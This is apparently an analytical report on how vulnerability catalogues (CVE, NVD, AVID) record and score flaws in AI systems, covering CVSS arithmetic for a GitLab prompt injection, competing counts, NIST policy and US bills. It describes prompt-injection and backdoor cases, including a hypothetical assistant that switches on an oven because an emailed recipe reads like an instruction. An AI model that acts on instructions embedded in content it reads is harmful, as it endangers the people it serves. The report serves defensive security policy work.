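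The proposal does not appear to have led to a tag that CNAs use. In November 2026 the record for OpsTree REMS had no tag, although it describes an attack on an AI assistant. The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix had only `x_open-source`, which is VulDB's own label. A CNA could presumably add an AI label in the same way, but this would be less useful if every CNA invented a different one.

Agreeing on what "AI-related" means would be harder than adding the field. The term could include the PyTorch loader that ran code from a model file, a backdoored model, and a Linux kernel bug that an AI found. The kernel bug is irrelevant to someone who wants to know how often models leak data. Two tags, one for flaws in a model's behaviour and one for flaws in the software around it, would be more informative, but CNAs would then argue about which applied to EchoLeak. A single broad tag would at least produce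 a list that researchers could sort for themselves.

### Scoring the prompt injection in GitLab

CVE-2024-3303 shows how much a severity score depends on judgment. CVSS converts each of the CNA's answers into a number. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, from the association of security response teams that maintains the system, gives these formulas for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component's own area of control:

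ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A measure harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. High harm is scored as 0.56 and no harm as 0. AV is the attack vector, AC the attack complexity, PR the privileges the attacker needs, and UI whether another user is involved.

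GitLab's answers are high harm to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability, so ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 1 = 0.8064 and the impact is 5.177. The attack works over a network (0.85), has high complexity (0.44), needs low privileges (0.62) and requires another user to do something (0.62). Then

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 1.182

The sum is 6.359, which rounds up to 6.4. That agrees with OpenCVE and falls in the "medium" band, from 4.0 to 6.9.

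If GitLab had rated the attack complexity as low, the formula would use 0.77 instead of 0.44. Exploitability would be 2.068 and the total 7.245, which rounds up to 7.3, or "high". Many organisations set repair deadlines by severity band, so this rating could determine whether an administrator has a week or a month to fix the flaw.

It is unclear whether an attack that works only some of the time has low or high complexity. The *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* explains that with low complexity an attacker "can expect repeatable success", while with high complexity success depends on conditions beyond her control. A language model's random choice of words is beyond her control, which suggests high complexity. But she may be able to try again. If an email attack works 14% of the time and she sends 20 independent emails, she has a 95% chance of at least one success, so she can expect to succeed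 even though she can't predict which email will work.

Low complexity seems the better answer if repeated attempts are easy and unlikely to attract attention. High makes more sense if the attacker gets only one chance or also needs something she can't arrange, such as a certain document already being in the conversation. GitLab didn't explain its answer in the record, so readers can't tell whether it had randomness or some other obstacle in mind.

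The answer on integrity matters even more. The description says that an attacker could extract the contents of a private issue, and mentions nothing that she could change. A third-party page, *CVE-2024-3303* (2025), attributes a different set of answers to the NVD, with low complexity and no harm to integrity, for a score of 5.7. The four combinations come out as follows, with the other answers unchanged:

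| | Complexity high | Complexity low |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity harm high | 6.4, medium | 7.3, high |
| Integrity harm none | 4.8, medium | 5.7, medium |

Changing the complexity rating moves the score by 0.9, and changing the integrity rating moves it by 1.6. These two judgments about one flaw account for the range from 4.8 to 7.3, though the people making them had all read much the same description. GitLab may have had unpublished reasons for its integrity rating; perhaps an assistant that can read an issue can also be made to edit one. If so, a sentence explaining this in the record would have resolved the disagreement.

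CVSS 4.0 splits version 3.1's attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers the defences an attacker has to get past, and a new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions in the target. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, includes among these conditions a race that the attacker must win, which may take several attempts. An attack that depends on the randomness of a model's output seems similar. But VulnCheck and VulDB both recorded no attack requirements for their prompt injections, so CNAs may not be interpreting the metric this way.

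The CVSS version also makes a surprising difference to the score. In a single record, the flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix scores 7.5 under CVSS 2.0, 6.3 under 3.1 and 5.3 under 4.0. The flaw in OpsTree REMS scores two points lower under 3.1, at 4.3, but the same under 4.0. A customer who sorts flaws by the 4.0 score would therefore give equal priority to the leak of some hidden instructions and to a flaw for which the finder's write-up appears, from its title, to show command execution.

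Severity is even harder to state for a flaw in a model itself. CVSS base scores represent qualities that FIRST describes as "constant over time and across user environments", but a backdoor that makes a model write a dangerous command does little harm if people only read the output, and may be critical if an agent runs the command with administrator rights. The CNA therefore has to assume some application when it scores the weights, and it should state which one so that customers can use the CVSS environmental metrics to adjust the score for their own systems.

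### Whether CVSS can tell attacks on language models apart

Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested this more broadly in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*. They collected 56 attacks from research papers and online databases, and had three language models score each attack under several systems, including CVSS. They averaged the three models' scores for each attack, then measured how much the scores varied across attacks using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

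The scores varied very little. Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the questions are poorly suited to such attacks, especially those that depend on context or offer a short list of fixed answers, as in CVSS. This is plausible because nearly every attack on a hosted model arrives over the network and needs few privileges, so those answers seldom distinguish one attack from another.

A cautious analyst might not rely too heavily on the result of any study in which language models did the scoring.

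Averaging three sets of scores can also hide disagreement and make the attacks look more alike than they are. Some of the 56 attacks may be about equally severe, so little variation in the scores is not necessarily a failure. A stronger test would have security analysts score the same attacks independently, then compare the scores with the harm each attack did in a working application.

### Alternatives to a CVSS score

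OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has drafted an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) aimed mainly at agents. Version 0.5, from 2025, starts with a CVSS base score and adds an agentic risk score. The assessor rates ten factors, such as autonomy, use of tools, memory and unpredictability, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each, and adds them up. The formula is

AIVSS = (CVSS + agentic risk score) / 2 × threat multiplier

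where the multiplier reflects how well developed the known exploits are.

AIVSS accounts for what an agent could do once an attacker has misled it, which CVSS leaves out. But because it averages the CVSS score with the agent's risk score, it can understate serious flaws in simple systems. With the multiplier at 1, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9 would score 9 in a highly autonomous agent but 6 in a simple chatbot with a risk score of 3. The chatbot's simplicity doesn't justify the lower score if the flaw exposes every customer's records. Randomness may also lower the CVSS score, because an attack is less likely to succeed, while raising the agent's risk score, because the operator is less able to foresee trouble. Both adjustments are reasonable separately, but they partly cancel out when averaged. The weights rest on expert judgment, and OWASP would need to show that different assessors reach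 similar scores before customers could rely on them.

Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* groups flaws by whether an attacker manipulates a model's individual responses, manipulates the model itself through its training, or infers information such as training data or weights. Microsoft then assigns a rating from low to critical without using a formula. For manipulated responses, the rating depends on how the product uses them. This suits AI flaws well, because a response that is harmless when a product only displays it can be dangerous when an agent acts on it. The scheme also covers poisoning and membership inference, which CWE doesn't. However, it serves Microsoft's own handling of reports, and a rating of "important" can't easily be compared with another supplier's score of 7.3. Microsoft still publishes CVSS scores for its Copilot flaws.

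The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2019, produces a decision instead of a score. In CISA's version, an organisation works through a tree of questions about whether anyone has exploited the flaw or published a proof of concept, whether an attacker can automate the attack, whether the attacker gains partial or total control, and how much the organisation's mission and the public's wellbeing depend on the affected system. The answers lead to one of four decisions: track the flaw, track it closely, attend to it sooner than usual, or act at once.

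For the GitLab flaw, CISA recorded no exploitation, no automation and a total technical impact, according to OpenCVE. With those answers, most organisations following the tree would track the flaw and repair it on their normal schedule, and only those with the most at stake would track it closely. Nobody has to choose between scores of 6.4 and 7.3, which is an advantage when the difference reflects how someone read a definition.

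SSVC still requires judgment at each step. "Total" impact normally means complete control of the software or disclosure of everything on the system, which seems high for a flaw whose description mentions one private issue. CISA recorded its answers on the day GitLab published the record, and the NVD later labelled one of GitLab's links as an exploit. If CISA had treated that link as a public proof of concept, organisations with the most at stake would have had to attend to the flaw sooner than usual.

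The answers can also be too coarse. CISA gave the same three answers for the flaws in OpsTree REMS and DeepSeek-Reasonix: a proof of concept exists, an attacker can't automate the attack, and the impact is partial. A hospital that used both products would have to distinguish the flaws by the last question, about how much its work depends on each product. The hospital knows this and the CNA doesn't, so the information probably fits better in that question than in a severity score that everyone shares.

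## How well the CVE List and the NVD cover AI flaws today

CVE Records have no standard field that marks a flaw as AI-related. Anyone counting such flaws has to decide what "AI-related" means, then search the records for keywords or read them. As a result, two security companies' figures for 2024 differ by a factor of almost 400.

### An automated reading of 128,000 records

The most systematic count is in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025). Maugeri and three co-authors built a system of AI agents that sorted about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into three groups. "Adversarial AI" covers flaws that involve an attack on a model, such as prompt injection. "AI supply chain" covers traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI depends on, presumably including PyTorch's faulty loader. Everything else is "non-AI".

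The system classified roughly 2,000 of the CVEs (about 1.57%) as relevant to AI. About 1,340 of these were supply-chain flaws (1.05% of all the CVEs) and about 670 were adversarial (0.52%). Suppliers and researchers began disclosing more adversarial flaws in 2024.

The agents followed an actor-critic pattern, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. A critic can catch careless mistakes, but two agents that read the same short description may well misread it in the same way. Because AI-related records are rare, even a small error rate can distort their count. If the system had wrongly labelled 0.5% of the non-AI records as AI-related, it would have added about 630 false cases, nearly a third of the AI-related total. The study's abstract gives no error rate, so its percentages are better treated as rough estimates.

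The system could also have missed AI flaws whose descriptions don't mention AI. Microsoft's second Copilot record, which doesn't mention a prompt, shows how this can happen. Maugeri recommends that future studies also use full advisories, related weakness types and more advanced language models.

The researchers then matched the adversarial flaws to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and found some of its categories underrepresented. They want more research on those categories and more detailed reporting. But a count of published records doesn't show whether an attack is rare in real products or whether people find it and it never gets a CVE ID. Both are plausible, because backdoors are hard to discover without the trigger, while OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE IDs to flaws on its own servers and CNAs have no agreed way to treat adversarial inputs.

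Measuring coverage properly would require an independent list of AI flaws to compare with the CVE List. The AI Vulnerability Database is too small for this, since Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023.

### Four flaws or two thousand

*State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025), by the vendor Fluency Security, has the lowest count. It reports four AI-related CVEs for 2024, all involving prompt injection, and thirteen for 2025 up to the time of writing. The company searched the NVD for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, and left out what it calls secondary tooling, such as WordPress plugins with AI features.

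At the other extreme, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, count 2,130 AI-related CVEs for 2025, up 34.6% from the year before, which implies about 1,580 for 2024. Their employer, Trend Micro, is also a security vendor. Its count includes flaws in agents and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. It apparently also includes flaws in graphics processors and other hardware, which may make up about half of the company's total for 2018 to 2025. A flaw in a graphics processor can matter to a company that trains models on it, but it may be equally dangerous on a computer that runs no AI.

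A third vendor, Expel, tracks more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs across 50 AI suppliers. Searching by supplier is easier, but it may include ordinary bugs in AI companies' products and miss prompt injection flaws in other companies' products.

Open-source software allows a closer check. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They found 295 advisories, then read the documentation of all 133 affected packages. Of the advisories, 35 (about 12%) concerned packages unrelated to language models. A vendor that relies on keywords without checking the documentation could overcount by a similar amount.

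Another 226 advisories concerned packages that directly run or coordinate language models. Fluency's count of thirteen for most of the same period can't include many of these, so it must have left out nearly all the ordinary bugs in such software. Yet Shifat and colleagues found mostly ordinary bugs. They found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models. The most common weakness types in the 295 advisories were code injection (24 cases), command injection (22) and deserialization of untrusted data (22).

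They also labelled a random sample of 100 advisories using OWASP's list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. Supply-chain risks accounted for 44%, excessive agency (giving a model too much autonomy or too many permissions) for 20% and prompt injection for 18%. Many advisories had more than one label. One advisory, for example, covers a flaw in the spacy-llm package that let an attacker run code through a prompt template. It correctly lists the flaw as code injection, but that weakness type does not show that the attack involves a prompt.

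This is partly why weakness types are a poor basis for counting AI flaws. In mid-October 2026, GCVE listed only 19 records under CWE-1427, the type for prompt injection. If the sample's 18% held for all 260 advisories it was drawn from, about 47 would involve prompt injection, in thirteen months of open-source advisories alone. The comparison is loose, because OWASP's labels describe how an attacker reaches a flaw, while a weakness type is supposed to name its cause. Still, the 19 records don't include EchoLeak or Amazon's agent-memory flaw, which the suppliers filed under other types. Nor can they be used to count the backdoors, leaks of training data or unsafe model files in the catalogue.

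| Count | What it includes | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | AI frameworks and implementations, without secondary tools | 2024 | 4 |
| GCVE | Records that cite CWE-1427 | To mid-October 2026 | 19 |
| Shifat and colleagues | GitHub advisories for packages definitely or possibly associated with language models | January 2025 to January 2026 | 260 |
| Maugeri, adversarial only | CVEs that involve attacks on models | 2021 to 2025 | About 670 |
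| Expel | CVEs from 50 AI suppliers | To the date of its analysis | Over 1,250 |
| Maugeri, all AI-related | Attacks on models, and ordinary flaws in AI's supply chain | 2021 to 2025 | About 2,000 |
| Girnus and colleagues | A broad range of AI products, apparently including hardware | 2025 | 2,130 |

Trend Micro's count for one year is larger than Maugeri's for nearly five years. An administrator who has to patch everything an AI system depends on may prefer Trend Micro's broader count. Maugeri's 670 is the most relevant figure here for judging whether the CVE List records weaknesses in models, though it probably consists mostly of flaws in applications, given how CNAs assign IDs.

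### What NIST stopped doing in April 2026

A flaw in the CVE List may still lack the data that the NVD used to add. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would no longer try to enrich every CVE. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but about 48,000 arrived, an average of 132 a day. At the early 2026 rate of 174 a day, more than 63,000 would arrive in a year, and about a third of them would go without enrichment if NIST's output stayed the same. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," said Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

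NIST now gives priority to three groups:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as defined under Executive Order 14028 of 2021.

Other new CVEs still appear in the NVD, with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved its backlog of unenriched CVEs from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can ask for enrichment by email, and NIST will schedule it "as resources allow".

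Two smaller changes may matter more for AI flaws. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one, so there will usually be no second score from NIST to reveal a disagreement like the one over GitLab's prompt injection. NIST will also reanalyse a changed record only if it knows of a change that materially affects its data. A CNA may have to keep adding newly discovered copies of a flawed model to a record for months, so the NVD entry could become out of date.

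### Which AI products still qualify

The KEV catalogue can include flaws in any type of product. In May 2025, for example, CISA added CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. But CISA adds a flaw only after somebody has exploited it. Expel found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the AI-related CVEs it tracks, or about 50, and it appears to use a broader test for exploitation than CISA does.

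NIST's definition of critical software covers programs that have certain powers, such as elevated privileges or direct access to computing or network resources, and programs that directly depend on a component with such powers. NIST's initial list of categories included operating systems, web browsers and security tools, but not AI. An assistant built into a browser should therefore qualify as part of the browser. But a machine-learning library doesn't qualify merely because a security tool uses it to detect malware. Amazon's Strands tools, which can let an agent run commands on the computer that hosts it, seem to fit the definition but none of the categories.

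The federal software group could be the widest. It probably includes Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab. A literal reading would also include PyTorch, which federal laboratories use, and any small package that a single agency has installed. Outsiders can't easily predict how NIST will apply this, because agencies don't publish complete lists of the software they run.

NIST will probably now ignore most AI frameworks by number of packages, since many of the 84 language-model packages that Shifat and colleagues identified are unlikely to have an obvious federal user. It is much less certain that NIST will ignore the few frameworks that most AI products depend on. Suppliers or GitHub had rated about two thirds of the advisories in the study high or critical, but a high severity score doesn't qualify a flaw for any of NIST's three groups.

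Downloadable models are the least likely to qualify, unless an agency uses them. Not qualifying may also affect them least, because the product names that NIST adds were never a good way to identify models and their copies.

### The work that AI-assisted bug finding creates

At an online forum on 30 July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) asked how AI bug-finding tools were affecting people who handle vulnerabilities. More than 700 people from 70 countries had registered. In a live poll, 49% of participants said they received and validated reports, and 44% said they assigned or published CVEs.

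Some participants had seen the number of reports rise tenfold or more. They described duplicates, invented evidence, and bugs with no security impact presented as vulnerabilities. Bad reports have also become harder to recognise. Several participants said obvious nonsense was disappearing, and reports now often look professional even when they are wrong. Others said quality had improved, especially in working demonstrations of attacks, but most of them still had more work. Validating reports, rather than finding vulnerabilities, had become the main bottleneck, and many participants mentioned burnout.

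These answers come from people who chose to attend an event on the subject, and the organisers called the poll a beta test. The poll is good evidence of the kinds of work AI creates, but weaker evidence of how common each kind is. Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security looked at publication data from individual CNAs and saw signs of recent growth, but warned against relying on anecdotes. A bug found by an AI tool still has to pass human review before it becomes a CVE Record.

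His colleague Jerry Gamblin objected to words such as "apocalypse". He argued that CVE is a naming system, so a longer list doesn't by itself mean more danger. More organisations now report flaws that might previously have gone undocumented, and only a small share of CVEs need urgent action. This is a fair reply to alarm about the size of the catalogue, but volunteer maintainers still have to read many reports to find the few that matter.

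AI also reduces some of the work. Participants used it to draft CVE descriptions, reproduce bugs and connect records with other data. But it was less dependable for the judgments that enrichment requires. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University reported that language models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the right weakness type. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that models tend to exaggerate severity when asked for a score, but do better when they assess each CVSS question separately.

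Most of this extra work concerns ordinary bugs, and that will probably continue because of how AI tools check their findings. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they concentrated on memory corruption because such flaws "can be validated with relative ease". A tool can run the program and see whether a memory checker reports an error, but no comparable check exists for whether a chatbot has broken an unwritten security policy. AI flaws could therefore become a smaller share of the CVE List even as their number grows.

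### Whether overloaded catalogues can take on more AI flaws

The number of records is not much of an obstacle to cataloguing AI flaws, although these flaws are harder to define and confirm than the ordinary bugs CNAs and NIST are already struggling with. Maugeri's 670 adversarial flaws over nearly five years come to roughly 140 a year. Even ten times as many would be about 1,400 a year, and the rise in daily CVEs between 2025 and early 2026 adds that many records in about five weeks.

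The objection is stronger if it is about the effort each record takes. An AI flaw may require dozens of trials, a debate over whether it is a vulnerability, and correspondence with several companies that each blame another. A CNA also has to examine the reports it refuses. If the programme appeared to accept anything that goes wrong in a model, people could submit thousands of screenshots of jailbreaks, and a count of published records would not reflect the work of rejecting them.

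Much of that work would probably fall on the CNAs of last resort. According to the CVE Program, Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that these CNAs already have to make decisions with incomplete technical information, and that AI tools keep finding flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects where nobody is clearly responsible. A fine-tuned model from an anonymous uploader also has no clearly responsible party. Clear rules on which AI flaws to refuse would reduce this burden. Leaving the definition vague keeps the burden high, since the reports still come in.

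Some researchers have stopped requesting CVE IDs. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a study of consumer robots, describes 38 flaws for which its team deliberately requested none. The team argues that AI finds flaws faster than the CVE system can catalogue them, that manufacturers decline to fix them even when told, and that IDs mainly serve as credentials for researchers. It also cites the NVD's backlog in 2024, when 93.4% of newly submitted CVEs went unanalysed for months. But a delay at the NVD doesn't stop a CNA from publishing a record, and if a manufacturer is unresponsive, that is a reason to give the flaw a public ID, so that the robots' owners can at least look it up before deciding whether to keep using them.

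CNAs can supply much of the data on AI flaws themselves, which supports the case for cataloguing more of these flaws despite the NVD's limits. A supplier often knows the cause of its own flaw better than a NIST analyst who has only the public links. GitLab, for example, named a weakness type for its prompt injection flaw when NIST could not. Amazon published a severity score and a fixed version for the approval flaw in Strands, so users didn't have to wait for NIST to learn which release to install.

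Records from research CNAs also have gaps. VulnCheck's record for OpsTree REMS has no CPE name or PURL for a scanner to match, and VulDB's record for DeepSeek-Reasonix omits the version that the finder apparently tested. NIST might have noticed the missing version while reading the references, or it might have made its own mistake, as it did with Log4Shell.

The programme could close some of these gaps by requiring a PURL for any package or model that has one. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already make it hard to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain it. Red Hat would benefit from better records, as would every customer who now has to check by hand.

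Leaving the data to CNAs removes an outside check on suppliers. A supplier has some reason to give its own product a low severity score or a vague description, and NIST will no longer routinely publish a separate score alongside the supplier's. CISA still adds its own assessments to some records, including the one for OpsTree, but it didn't supply that record's missing product name. Outsiders can't inspect a hosted model's weights or check how a flaw was fixed, so customers may have little information beyond the supplier's description.

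## Changing the existing catalogues or building a separate one

Since 2024, members of the US Congress have introduced at least four bills that would change how the government catalogues AI flaws. None appears to have become law. Three would have NIST fit these flaws into the NVD and plan for the ones that don't fit. The fourth would let NIST either create a new database or use an existing one.

### The bills of 2024

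Warner and Tillis (2024), in *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a summary of their Senate bill, argued that federal agencies already had the expertise to track AI vulnerabilities. But they expected some AI systems to need other methods, because such systems are opaque and their failures are hard to reproduce. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), set deadlines that would have run from the day it became law:

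- **30 days:** NIST starts a review, with outside groups, of whether the voluntary standards for reporting vulnerabilities suit AI. A report to Congress is due 180 days after the review.
- **180 days:** NIST starts updating the NVD's procedures to cover AI vulnerabilities as far as practicable, and CISA does the same for the CVE Program.
- **180 days:** Each agency identifies what makes its catalogue unsuitable for some AI vulnerabilities, and develops other procedures for those.
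- **One year:** NIST and CISA open a public database of AI security and safety incidents, based on voluntary reports and public sources.

The bill would have given the agencies 180 days to start updating their catalogues and the same 180 days to develop a substitute for whatever did not fit. Under a literal reading, the substitute could have been due before anyone knew how much the update would cover. The bill also gave no criteria for deciding when a catalogue was unsuitable, so NIST, which was already struggling with ordinary bugs, might have moved every difficult flaw to the new process.

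CISA could not have done its part alone either, because it would have had to persuade the CVE Board to change the programme's rules.

The bill provided no money. Warminsky reported in *It's time to rethink the national vulnerabilities database for the AI era* that NIST had already warned of backlogs, and that Warner's spokesperson said the senator supported full funding for the agency. BillTrack50 (2024) lists the bill's last action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 1 May 2024.

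The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), or H.R. 9720, was a more cautious bill from that autumn. It covered the NVD but gave CISA no duty to change the CVE Program. It would have had NIST define AI vulnerabilities and identify which ones the NVD could not handle, then support new standards, and only then start updating the database "as appropriate". This order is more sensible than the Senate's, but the update had no deadline and depended on "the availability of appropriations". The bill's definition of a vulnerability included weaknesses that somebody could trigger by accident, which the CVE Program's definition does not clearly include.

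Under H.R. 9720, NIST would have brought companies, researchers and agencies together to consider whether tracking incidents was worth the cost, and reported to Congress within three years. The bill would not have created an incident database. According to MeriTalk, the House Science Committee approved it by voice vote. AIP's bill tracker, *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), dates the approval to 25 September, five days after the bill's introduction, and lists no later action. Both 2024 bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

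Deborah Ross, the main sponsor of H.R. 9720, kept trying. Her office's *Ross Bill Included in Bipartisan Proposal to Advance American Leadership in AI* announced that a package of more than 20 AI bills included hers.

### The bills of 2026

On 18 June 2026, Ross and two colleagues introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill no longer mentions the NVD by name. Under the amended text, NIST would build infrastructure for voluntary reporting and tracking of AI flaws, including a new national database or a modified existing one. NIST could run the database itself or leave that to universities and other research institutions. It would have three years to report to Congress, and the text provides no funding.

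The bill's definition of a flaw closely follows the CVE Program's wording about violated policies, but extends it from security to safety and "other undesirable effects". A flaw doesn't have to involve malicious intent or actual harm. The new database could therefore include a chatbot's tendency to give dangerous medical advice, even if no attacker was involved. The NVD gets its records from the CVE List, but if NIST chose to modify the NVD instead of building a new database, it would have to add flaws that no CNA would accept.

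The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved H.R. 9333 without opposition. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills in a wider package before the committee had reached the House floor. Jay Obernolte, who helped write that package, hoped to combine its parts into one bill for a vote in December. H.R. 9333 was probably also waiting for a floor vote, though Saxena does not mention it.

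Warner also returned with a larger bill, which he planned to introduce on 21 July, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Most attention went to a different part of the bill. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that this part would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most advanced models at least 21 days before release.

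The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) repeats most of the 2024 bill's provisions on cataloguing, including the 180-day deadline for NIST and CISA and the search for flaws that don't fit the existing catalogues. It also requires NIST to plan a reform of the NVD to handle the many bugs that AI finds in ordinary software, and to start using AI to describe vulnerabilities. Cataloguing AI flaws and handling these bugs could compete for the same staff. If NIST has to choose, it will probably start with the bugs that already fill its queue.

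The Senate's 2026 bill describes its incident database in more detail than its predecessor did. NIST would have to identify what caused each incident, such as the AI system itself, its deployment, or misuse. Reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, which might encourage companies to submit them but would prevent outsiders from checking the evidence. NIST would also have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident.

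An incident is an event, and a flaw can exist for years without causing one. To count as an incident under the bill, an event has to "materially increase" a risk, and NIST would have 180 days to publish guidance on what that means. A researcher who discovers a serious flaw while testing a system in a laboratory may therefore have no incident to enter in the database.

All four bills rely on voluntary reports of flaws and incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act would instead require developers of the most advanced models to tell the Department of Commerce about dangerous activity within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. These reports would help a regulator watch a few large companies, but they are not designed to tell customers which product to update.

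### What the White House has asked for

President Trump's Executive Order 14306, from June 2025, gave the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to include AI software vulnerabilities in their existing vulnerability procedures. The requirement covers tracking incidents and sharing signs that an attacker has compromised an AI system. An agency could comply by changing its internal procedures, since the order does not require it to request CVE IDs or publish what it finds.

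The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which operators of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure could exchange warnings about threats to AI. The plan also encouraged agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks still described the centre as yet to be established.

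Members of such a centre could warn each other quickly and in confidence, but it would not replace a catalogue, because customers outside the group would still need a public identifier to look up. Neither document has visibly changed the CVE Program's rules.

### A flaw to test the designs on

Suppose a company sells HomeHand, an assistant that reads its owner's messages and controls household appliances. HomeHand uses Cedar, a language model from another company. A friend emails the owner a recipe that begins "Heat the oven to 220 degrees", and HomeHand turns the oven on while nobody is home.

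This is a safety problem because the house could burn down even though the friend meant no harm, and a security problem because a stranger could send such an email on purpose. A researcher tests HomeHand version 4.1 with 200 ordinary recipes, and the oven comes on 6 times. When she tests it with 200 messages worded to cause the problem, the oven comes on 90 times.

HomeHand's supplier releases version 4.2, which doesn't turn on any heating appliance until the owner confirms on her phone. This blocks the attack whatever Cedar outputs, as long as the owner reads the question before she taps "yes". Cedar still treats recipes as instructions, and other companies use it to control space heaters and workshop tools.

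### Extending CVE and the NVD

Under this design, CNAs would record AI flaws in the CVE List under clearer rules, with fields for details such as a model's ancestry and whether a fix only lowers the risk. The NVD would keep adding product names and severity scores to the records it prioritizes. Palo Alto Networks wants the CVE Program to go further and accept entries for backdoored models and poisoned datasets. The firm argues that companies will adopt new standards fastest through a system they already use.

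This is a good argument for anything a scanner can match. Suppose a property company has installed HomeHand in 300 holiday flats. If the CVE Record lists version 4.1 as affected and 4.2 as fixed, the company's existing scanner can find the flats that need the update, and nobody has to install new scanning software or learn about a new database. But Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, doesn't propose specific fields or explain how a CNA would confirm that a model contains a backdoor.

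The researcher would report the flaw to HomeHand's supplier, or to a CNA of last resort if the supplier were not a CNA. The CNA would check the report. CISA and NIST would continue to pay for the catalogues, and the CNAs would pay for the extra testing.

The friend's recipe is a harder case. If the owner reports only that her oven came on by itself, a CNA could refuse an ID because no attacker gained anything. A careful CNA would notice that a stranger could do the same thing deliberately, but the owner may not think to mention that. The CVE Program could prevent this by accepting safety failures that involve no attacker, but people would then have reason to report every wrong answer and every mistake a robot makes. The program would become a general register of product defects, run by people whose expertise is in security.

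A regulator responsible for household appliances would learn from the CVE Record that version 4.1 is faulty, but not how many ovens came on or whether anyone was hurt. Other companies that use Cedar might not learn anything, because the record might not mention the model. The CVE ID is correctly assigned to HomeHand, since a change to HomeHand closes the route.

Extending the existing catalogues works best for the AI vulnerabilities that most resemble ordinary software bugs. It could fail if CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) keep rejecting safety problems, or if they accept so many that security warnings become harder to find.

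### A separate database for AI flaws

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a broader catalogue that sorts problems into security, ethics and performance, and by stage of development. One of its reports describes bias in a small language model that rates text as positive or negative. The model rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. CNAs would probably not assign a CVE ID for that, but a company that uses the model to sort customer reviews might want to know about it.

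AVID also shows how hard it is to keep such a catalogue going. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 10 reports of concrete cases on its website besides the 40 vulnerability entries, and none were from 2024. In early 2026, the CVE List gained 50 records about every seven hours. The comparison is partly unfair because hundreds of CNAs write CVE Records, while AVID depends on contributors. But a property company still has little reason to check a database that changes so rarely.

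A separate database can attract more material if it collects news of actual harm. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, the AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents by March 2026, based on 5,499 reports. Its basic fields, such as the date and the system involved, are nearly always complete, but the optional fields, which would let a regulator search by type of harm or cause of failure, are often incomplete. People seem willing to describe what happened, but few do the extra work of classifying it.

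Longpre and co-authors approached the problem from the perspective of people who find flaws. Their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to coordinate reports that concern several companies. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, provides much of what the paper called for in standard reporting and coordination. While designing it, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI companies, CISA and MITRE.

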